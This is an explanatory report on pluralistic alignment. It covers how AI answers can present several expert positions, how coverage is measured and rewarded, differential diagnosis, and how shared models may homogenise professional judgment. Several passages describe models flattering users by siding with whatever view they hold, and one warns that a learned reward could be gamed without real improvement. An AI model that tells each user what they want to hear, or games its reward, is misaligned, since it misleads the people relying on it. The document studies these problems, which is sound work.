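| Overton | Explains the case for immediate referral (R) and for testing first (T) | Physicians disagree, and why |
| Steerable | Recommends R if told to put early diagnosis first, and T if told to avoid needless referrals | One view, which someone selected |
| Distributional | Recommends R in 60% of its answers and T in 40% | One view, which chance selected |

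Overton pluralism best suits a patient who asks once and reads one answer. A distributional model matches the panel's mix of opinions only across many conversations, and the patient sees only one. Such a model is more useful for simulating a population or piloting a survey. Sorensen and colleagues warn that it would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer excludes unreasonable answers.

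Steering suits a hospital with its own referral policy, or a lawyer who wants to hear the other side's best argument, but a patient may not know which viewpoints are available. Steering is also hard to verify from recommendations alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, the models were about equally accurate even though they followed the intended reasoning to very different degrees.

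### Deciding which positions count

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. For medical advice, the relevant population is presumably physicians, but the developer has to decide what to ask them. If the ten physicians each name only the best option, the reasonable answers are R and T. If each physician instead marks their top two choices as acceptable, T gets ten votes, R gets six and waiting a week (W) gets four. W would then count as reasonable under a 40% threshold but not under a majority threshold.

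Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, show how much can depend on this choice. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three AI answers to each of 107 questions. Three people judged the answers to each question, and they could accept any number of them. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

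On 85 of the questions (79%), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer would discard the others. Chua and colleagues call this loss preference-validity compression. The answer in one position was the single winner on only 14 questions but had majority support on 73.

The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some reflect coherent local or cultural perspectives. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, which would score every answer instead of keeping only the winner. But their method of asking which answers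 are acceptable, as well as which is best, would be easy to use with physicians or lawyers.

### Measuring coverage

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a test of Overton pluralism needs two measures. If H is the set of positions that the chosen people support and M is the set of positions in the model's answer, then:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

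Suppose H contains R and T but not W. An answer that gives only R has coverage of 0.5 and validity of 1. An answer that lists R, T and W has coverage of 1 and validity of 0.67. Coverage alone would reward a model for listing every option it could produce.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether an answer represented their own view. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and took 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other contested subjects from two existing collections. Each participant answered three questions, rated eight models' answers to the same questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used these votes to group people with similar views. A model counted as covering a view if the people who held it gave its answer an average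 rating of at least 4.

The eight models each covered between 35% and 41% of the views. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 17%. Together, the eight models covered only 69%. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each view by its number of supporters, the models averaged 48%. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%, so the models often failed to represent even the most popular view.

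The same method could work for professionals. Physicians who would test first are the best judges of whether an answer states their case properly. But people can feel well represented by an answer that repeats their factual mistake, so someone would still have to check the facts.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict them for the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the human ones gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh in the human ratings but first in the predictions. A developer who used predictions like these as a training reward could easily teach a model to score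 well without representing more people.

### Demonstrations and rubrics that include both views

The simplest training method is to write demonstrations that contain several positions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest collecting a set of reasonable answers and training the model to produce a synthesis. One physician from each side of the panel could write the case for their own choice, and an editor could combine the two. Both physicians should check the result, because an editor who finds one argument less convincing may weaken it.

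With separate demonstrations, greedy decoding shows the user only one view. If every demonstration explains both views, the most likely answer will too.

A rubric can reward the same thing. For the panel's patient, it might give 3 points for the case for referral, 3 for the case for testing, 4 for naming what would decide between them, and 2 for reporting how the physicians split. It could deduct 4 points if the answer presents waiting as equally good, since all ten physicians prefer a test. An answer that argues well for referral alone would score 3 out of 12, and one that says only "Doctors disagree, so ask your own" would score 0.

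The training data also needs questions with one accepted answer, and responses to these should lose points for inventing alternatives. Otherwise, the model may learn to present more than one position on every question.

### Rewards for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned small models on about 16,000 AI-written answers, each with a list of perspectives followed by a summary. In the next stage, a smaller network compared each perspective in a new answer with a reference list. One perspective could match only one item on the list, so a vague sentence couldn't get credit for several. Leaving out a small bonus for format and the steps in which training awards the points, the reward was:

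reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × (distinct perspectives / perspectives listed)

The next table applies this to the panel, with R and T as the reference list.

| Perspectives in the answer | Coverage | Validity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| R and T | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| R, T and R again in other words | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| R, T and W | 1 | 0.67 | 1.8 |

The formula penalises repetition but not an extra position that no expert supports. A developer using it for medical advice would need to add a term for validity.

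Without the penalty for repetition, answers kept getting longer during training while coverage stayed about the same, at 53.9 compared with 54.6 on questions with five reference perspectives. Giving the penalty as much weight as coverage reduced the coverage score to 43.7.

On the researchers' own test set, a trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 for coverage. Without this training, the same model scored 27.3 when explicitly prompted for several perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. The test favoured the trained model because the test and training questions came from the same dataset. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with an AI judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 and the trained model 0.428, which was still clearly better than the 0.337 the small model scored with prompting alone.

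These results show that a coverage reward can change a model's behaviour, but an AI model generated the reference perspectives and people only reviewed them. For a professional question, practitioners would have to supply the list of perspectives. If the list contained only the majority's arguments, the reward would train the model to omit everyone else's.

### Separate models for separate perspectives

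Another method, Modular Pluralism, trains a separate model for each community and combines them with a main model. For the panel, one model could learn from the six physicians who prefer R and another from the four who prefer T. The way of combining them depends on the goal:

- For an Overton answer, both models write a reply and the main model summarises them.
- For a steerable answer, the main model picks the reply that fits the requested view.
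- For a distributional answer, the system averages the two models' probabilities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on health questions, such as whether to donate a kidney or refuse a vaccine. Its dataset has 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions and covers all three goals. For each of the eight chat-tuned models, asking for several perspectives gave better Overton coverage than Modular Pluralism, with 23% to 41% of the listed values covered compared with 15% to 25%. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching the distribution of opinion.

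When a main model summarises the others, the answer can become generic, as it did on the kidney question. The prompted answer mentioned the risk to the donor, unequal access to healthcare, and cultural and religious taboos, while the combined system mostly advised the user to consult a professional and consider all the factors. But the community models in this test specialised in general political and cultural perspectives, not medicine, so models trained on two real schools of physicians might do better.

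### Differential diagnoses

Physicians already have a standard way to set out several possibilities. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied such lists in dermatology, where AI models had to choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Six dermatologists gave these lists for one case:

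| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanocytic naevus, melanoma or bruising | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic naevus |

A haemangioma is a benign growth of blood vessels, while melanoma is a dangerous cancer. The usual method of combining the six dermatologists' rankings gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. If tied conditions each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. The standard evaluation then treats haemangioma as the correct answer, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma.

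Two AI models each listed three possible conditions for this case. Both included haemangioma, so both would pass the standard test, but only Model B included melanoma. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model of the dermatologists' lists to generate many plausible versions of the panel's overall ranking, and counted how often each AI model's list contained the top-ranked condition. Model A's list contained it in 70% of the versions and Model B's in all of them. With a second statistical model, the figures were 52% and 99%.

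The top condition was notably uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. The classifiers had trained on weighted lists instead of single diagnoses, but they still did much worse when the test compared their top two or three conditions with the dermatologists'. A case's apparent uncertainty depends partly on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. The method can't determine the right level of trust, so Stutz and colleagues report results for several levels.

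A list of three diagnoses can still leave out the right one. In one of two datasets in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024), dermatologists' top three included the reference diagnosis 92% of the time when a panel was unanimous and 62% when its members all disagreed. An AI model's top three did so 82% and 63% of the time. Some of the drop may come from the reference diagnosis, which is presumably least reliable when the panel disagrees.

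Reinforcement learning can train a model to list several defensible answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward a model for writing several candidate answers in one reply. Compared with training for a single answer, this improved coverage and the accuracy of the model's stated uncertainty on medical diagnosis and other tasks. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) rewards each distinct correct diagnosis only once across a group of attempts. If five attempts correctly name diabetes and two correctly name high blood pressure, their total reward is 2, not 7. This encourages the model to look for less obvious diagnoses, but cannot teach it one that none of its attempts mentions, so the method also trains directly on the full list of recorded diagnoses.

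A patient can have all of these conditions at once, whereas a mole either is or isn't a melanoma. For competing diagnoses, a useful answer also has to include a way to tell them apart. The dermatologists had only photographs, but in a clinic they could have asked questions or taken a biopsy. The patient in the table could be told that a haemangioma is most likely, that a photograph cannot rule out melanoma, and that an examination, with a biopsy if needed, would settle the diagnosis.

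### Guidelines and courts that disagree

More information doesn't always settle a disagreement between guidelines. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. In 2015, the American Cancer Society advised yearly mammograms from 45 to 54, with the option to start at 40. Yearly screening finds some cancers sooner but causes more false alarms, so the best interval depends partly on how a woman weighs the two. A model that averaged the two intervals and advised a mammogram every 18 months would follow neither guideline.

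Legal disagreements need different treatment, because some courts have authority over others. Suppose most courts let a tenant withhold rent when the heating fails, but the appeal court that binds her local court does not. The model's answer should start with the binding decision. If no higher court has decided the point and local judges differ, it should tell the tenant that she could lose and face eviction.

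Xu and colleagues suggest that when an institution has to reach one decision, an AI system could give a single result and record the competing views in its reasoning, as courts do when they publish dissents.

### False balance and vague answers

Setting out two positions can make them look equally credible when they aren't. Sorensen and colleagues list this false balance as a risk of Overton pluralism. It may be common, since language models tested on *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, tended to overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contained.

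Benchmarks can encourage false balance too. For a question on gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views, one held by about 61% of participants and another by about 5%. Their main score gives equal credit for covering either. Their weighted score gives more credit for the popular view, but a model then loses little credit for omitting a small minority's view, even if that minority has noticed a danger.

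Sorensen and colleagues propose that the answer state how much support or certainty each position has, though they note that language models struggle to do this. If six of ten randomly chosen physicians prefer referral, the share of the whole profession that prefers it could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the answer should say "six of the ten physicians we asked" and not "60% of physicians". It should also give reasons, because a majority can share an outdated belief.

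A more practical objection is that a patient who asks what to do may get a long essay and no advice. None of the studies discussed here tested whether people make better decisions after reading several positions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked whether answers represented views that people already held, so we can learn little from their results about people who have no view yet. Some patients might make worse decisions or put off deciding.

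A good answer can reduce this risk by starting with what the experts agree on. All ten physicians think a test is better than waiting a week, so the patient should hear first that doing nothing for now is a poor choice. The answer can then separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about priorities. In the earlier example, two physicians who weighed a missed disease differently against a needless referral had referral thresholds of about 5% and 17%. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the chance of disease is between those thresholds. If new information put the chance at 3%, neither would refer, and at 20% both would.

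If the chance of disease is 10%, as the panel estimates, immediate referral makes sense for anyone who considers a missed disease more than nine times as bad as a needless referral. Few patients could say whether they do, but the model could explain that 90 of every 100 people referred would turn out not to have the disease. It could then ask whether the patient would accept those odds to avoid a delay, so that the patient doesn't have to settle the medical debate.

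Some people will still want a recommendation. The model can give one and say whose it is, for example by adding that six of the ten physicians would refer the patient and the other four would test first. Refusing would ignore the request, and every physician on the panel reached a decision.

### Agreeing with whoever asks

A model's answers can cover many views overall even if each user gets only the view they want to hear. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that measures of coverage miss this problem. Suppose patients who fear a late diagnosis always get the case for referral, and patients who dislike hospitals always get the case for testing. A researcher looking at all the answers would see both positions, but each patient would see only one.

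*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the separate claims people made in real online discussions. The models covered fewer of those claims when the user revealed their own belief. A benchmark with only neutral questions would therefore overestimate how many views users hear in practice.

Training can reduce a model's tendency to side with whoever is describing a conflict. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested its method partly on posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one test, the model read the same conflict as told by each side, and the researchers counted how often it sided with the narrator both times. Their method had the lowest rate of this error among the methods compared, and it did not achieve this by blaming the narrator too often.

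Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to change its position when it has a reason to, not because the user insists. If the patient mentions that the laboratory takes two weeks to return results, the case for testing first weakens and the answer should change. If the patient only repeats that they don't want to see a specialist, the model can respect that choice, but it should still mention that six of the ten physicians would refer them today.

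## Professional judgment when many people consult the same model

The physician deciding on the referral may also ask a model, and so may the colleague who gives a second opinion. More than 80% of US physicians reported using AI in their work in 2026, over twice the share in 2023, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* If physicians all consult a model that favours one defensible answer, disagreement may shrink across the profession, including among the experts who produce the next round of training data.

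### What a second opinion is worth

Averaging several judgments reduces error because some of the experts' mistakes cancel out. The formula used earlier for simulated panels shows how a correlation of ρ between the errors of n judges weakens this effect. Rewritten in units of one judgment's variance, it is:

variance of the average = ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each divided by n². This sum is 1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n, which rearranges to the formula.

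With five experts, a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.36 and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.84. Adding experts can never bring the figure below the correlation itself. A thousand physicians with a correlation of 0.8 would therefore be less reliable together than two with a correlation of 0.2, for whom the figure is 0.6.

But a shared model may also make each physician more accurate. Suppose it cuts the variance of each physician's judgments from 1 to 0.5 and raises the correlation between physicians from 0.2 to 0.8. A patient who sees one physician benefits, and so does a patient who averages the judgments of two or three. With four or more physicians, the average is less accurate than it would be without the model. With five, its variance rises from 0.36 to 0.42.

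The same reasoning applies when the model gives the second opinion. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a model is a useful second reader only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the clinician. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, groups that combined physicians with language models diagnosed more accurately than groups of either alone, because a physician often supplied the diagnosis the models had missed. That advantage would probably shrink if the physicians had read the models' answers first.

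### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

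If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the next name on the same list, and neither firm will hire a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low. A separate evaluator would give the second firm a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates.

The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings have different first choices, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second.
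- The second firm hires a better candidate, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, no matter how accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to use, whatever its rival does. But the two firms' hires would be better on average if neither used it.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates if the evaluators' errors follow a bell curve. The first condition fails in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, and sharing an algorithm does no harm there. The loss can be small, at about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring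 market with shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

The theorem concerns choices that use up an option, so it may fit research funders who pick projects from the same list. The correlation formula is a better guide for physicians, because two of them can make the same diagnosis.

### How alike different models are

Professionals could make their errors less correlated by consulting different models, if those models made different mistakes. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

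Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that answers expressing different ideas still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. It is unclear how much of it is specific to AI without people's answers to the same questions.

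Similar wording can also express different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, had become more alike in wording, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged.

Shared errors are a more direct test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

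In a simulation with real résumés, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had instead picked a quarter of the applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of this gap is legitimate, because firms that judged well would tend to reject the same unsuitable people.

Random guessing may be too low a baseline for the multiple-choice questions as well, since some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared flaw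 looks hard. They found no excess agreement when they analysed only one family of similar prediction programs, but they did find some once they added other kinds of program.

On the legal questions in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people disagreed with one another much more than models from different families did, though some of the human disagreement was presumably noise. But the choice of model can still matter. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models graded the same clinical answers with the same rubric. On one set of diagnostic cases, GPT-5 gave an average score of 59%, while Gemini and the physicians both gave an average of 74%. A hospital that switched models could therefore get quite different grades.

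### What AI does to the spread of judgments

Much of the evidence on professionals comes from medical images, because researchers can show several readers the same images with and without the same software. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight French pathologists diagnose 115 biopsies of the larynx once with an AI model's prediction and once without, at least two weeks apart. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* tested five clinicians. *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* covers pathologists' scoring of two proteins, Ki67 and HER2, in tumour samples, and *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* includes six radiologists.

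| Task | Kappa between readers without AI | Kappa with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies of the larynx | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Children's hip fractures | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Breast cancer, Ki67 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer, HER2 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Prostate MRI | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Accuracy rose along with agreement in the first two studies. For hip fractures, the less experienced readers' average AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.818. Perfect agreement on the breast cancer samples is harder to interpret, because pathologists who all accepted the software's count would agree whether or not the count was right. The radiologists reading prostate scans gave almost the same scores with AI as without it.

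In the larynx study, pathologists' accuracy on invasive cancer rose from 90.2% without AI to 92.7% with it. They missed 35 cancers in 312 readings with AI, compared with about 54 without it. The AI model had missed six of the 39 cancers. Pathologists using it missed those six in 19 of 48 readings (40%), but missed the other 33 in only about 6% of readings. The six slides were difficult, but in five of the 19 readings the same pathologist had found the cancer when working without AI. Over half of the cancers missed with AI were therefore on the same six slides, where a second pathologist with the same software would help least. The model had marked all six predictions as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists did not heed the warning.

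*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found a similar pattern with 40 written cases. Before the physicians had help from a language model, the model and most physicians at both levels of seniority correctly diagnosed 16 of the cases. With its help, that number rose to 27, but the number they all got wrong fell only from four to three. The model helped physicians a great deal on cases it diagnosed correctly, but did little to correct the errors they shared with it.

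Help from AI can also narrow skill gaps by slightly lowering the performance of the most skilled. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students' agreement with the reference diagnosis rose from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.66, while specialist radiologists' fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a drop small enough to be chance. The software alone scored 0.67.

Advice doesn't always make professionals' judgments more alike. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that doctors' doses varied less when the recommended dose was lower than what doctors chose unaided, but varied more when it was higher. The effect was the same when the advice came from peers. Doses may have varied more because some doctors followed a high recommendation and others ignored it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care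 transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, an algorithm could barely tell from physicians' notes whether they had used the chatbot.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on scientific reviewers, run with the organisers of ICML, a major machine learning conference. The researchers randomly moved 1,686 papers to reviewers who were not allowed to use language models, and compared them with 15,191 papers whose reviewers could mostly use one to understand the paper or polish their text. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.72. The standard deviations mainly reflect differences between papers, so they don't show whether reviewers of the same paper agreed more when they could use a model. No reviewer was allowed to ask a model to judge the paper.

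*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than reviews written without AI, by 0.25 points for papers written by people and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the difference may arise because more generous reviewers are more likely to use AI.

The evidence from law is more limited. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people checked debt-collection cases faster and more accurately with AI. That improvement doesn't by itself show whether the reviewers' remaining errors became more alike.

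### Less noise or fewer views

A higher kappa can mean that experts make fewer slips, which is a benefit, or that some have given up a considered opinion. In the earlier example, Physician X gave Answer 1 a 9 and then a 7, and Physician Y gave it a 5 and then a 3. If AI removed only the occasion noise, X would give it an 8 both times and Y a 4 both times. If they both gave it a 6, their lasting disagreement would have disappeared too. A study can therefore separate the two effects by having each expert judge every case at least twice with AI and twice without.

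Experts who use the same model can reach similar accuracy and still disagree about individual cases. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians' accuracy on one group of diseases varied widely without AI and was between 47% and 50% with it. This isn't enough to show that their diagnoses converged, because two physicians who are each right half the time may be right about different patients.

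An experiment with the general public suggests that AI narrows disagreement both on questions with a correct answer and on matters of preference. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, from forecasting share prices to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot tended to support whatever they already favoured, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The narrowing was about as large on tasks that depended on personal preferences, which have no correct answer to show whether the new choices were better.

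### When experts use AI to produce training data

Labels collected from professionals may partly reflect the current model's recommendations. Suppose 60% of a profession favour immediate referral (R) and 40% favour testing first (T). A model trained on their labels recommends R nearly every time, as the hypothetical panel's policy can after preference training. Suppose also that before each new round of labelling, a quarter of the remaining supporters of T adopt the model's answer.

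| Round | Experts who choose R | Chance that two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 65% |
| 4 | 83% | 72% |

This process adds no new information about patients, but a developer who saw only the last column might conclude that the profession was settling the question. The same could happen with demonstrations if physicians edit the model's draft, and with rubrics if they start from its list of criteria. A quality check based on agreement would speed up the process by removing the experts who still choose T.

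*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses a similar loop in writing. In its mathematical model, whether authors converge on one style depends on whether they share an LLM or each have a personalised one, and on whether their writing influences the LLM in turn. Personalised LLMs can preserve differences between authors.

Nobody knows how many experts use AI when they label data, but the rate among other annotators is high. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to write text, and a later survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Bans do not fully prevent this. At ICML, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were barred from using a language model said they had used one anyway, and the survey excluded those the organisers had already caught.

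AI suggestions can also influence people who do their own work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers shifted their labels on a subjective task towards a language model's suggestions. The study doesn't establish whether experts would be less influenced. But some pathologists using AI missed cancers they had found unaided, which suggests that expertise is only partial protection.

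A developer can keep the judgment each expert made before seeing any AI output, much as a Delphi study keeps its first-round answers. Comparing these with the experts' later judgments shows how much of the later agreement came from the model. Having some experts work under supervision without AI would provide a further check.

### The case for more agreement

Variety among experts is much less attractive to the people they judge. In the Second Circuit experiment, the sentence for the same crime depended heavily on the judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that models fitted to one judge's decisions often predicted other judges' decisions badly. A panel's average would be more reliable than any one judge's sentence, but each defendant is sentenced by a single judge. Treating like cases differently is an injustice in itself, even if the errors cancel out across the court system.

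AI might reduce inconsistency in professional judgment. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated a legal experiment in which judges had paid little attention to the law and their rulings "seemed rather random". GPT-5 followed the law consistently. The study defined a correct ruling as the one the law gives, so its result is a good argument for using AI where the law gives an answer. Where the law leaves room for discretion, consistency could mean that one contestable approach decides every case. A court could instead choose its approach openly and let people appeal against it.

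Models can also introduce professionals to views that their colleagues don't hold. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said they used language models to find diagnoses they had not considered. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." In a hospital where everyone refers patients immediately, a model that explains the case for testing first would add a view. If the same model explains the case for immediate referral in a hospital where everyone tests first, variety could increase within both hospitals while the difference between them shrinks. A study of a single hospital could easily miss that the hospitals were becoming more alike.

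This benefit depends on the model presenting more than one position, and people may struggle with too much disagreement. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people generally made more accurate decisions after seeing the opinions of three AI advisers, even when the advisers disagreed. Their accuracy did not improve significantly when five advisers were split almost evenly.

### Consensus training or shared data

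If models give the same answer to a question that divides experts, developers may have trained them on majority labels, or the models may have learned the answer earlier from much the same books and websites. The remedy depends on the cause. Keeping the experts' vote shares would help in the first case, while the second may call for more varied text. For the choice between R and T, these observations would help to distinguish them:

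| Observation | If consensus training is the cause | If shared pretraining data is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before post-training | Models give both R and T | Models already favour the same answer |
| Same original model, trained on vote shares instead of majority labels | The minority's answer returns | The minority's answer may return here, but models still agree on questions the labels don't cover |
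| A request for the minority's best argument | The model gives it well | The argument is weak or missing |

The last test is the easiest to run but the least conclusive, because a model's training data may include many copies of a good argument for T and still include far more recommendations of R.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that researchers have most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of narrower output. But much of that evidence concerns variety within one model, and a model can become less varied without becoming more like other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a link between shared errors and a shared base architecture. Either data or training methods could explain this link, because models built on the same base often have both in common.

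Jiang and colleagues list synthetic data, along with shared data sources, as a possible reason for the similarity between models. A developer who trains a model on the outputs of another company's model copies the effects of both its pretraining and its post-training, so even comparing models before and after post-training could mislead about where the similarity comes from.

A controlled experiment could avoid this by training two models from scratch on separate collections of human-written text, then training one copy of each on the majority labels and another on the full vote shares. If the two models agreed too much only after training on majority labels, the labels would be the cause. If they differed under both kinds of label, but two models trained on the same text did not, the shared text would be the cause of the agreement.
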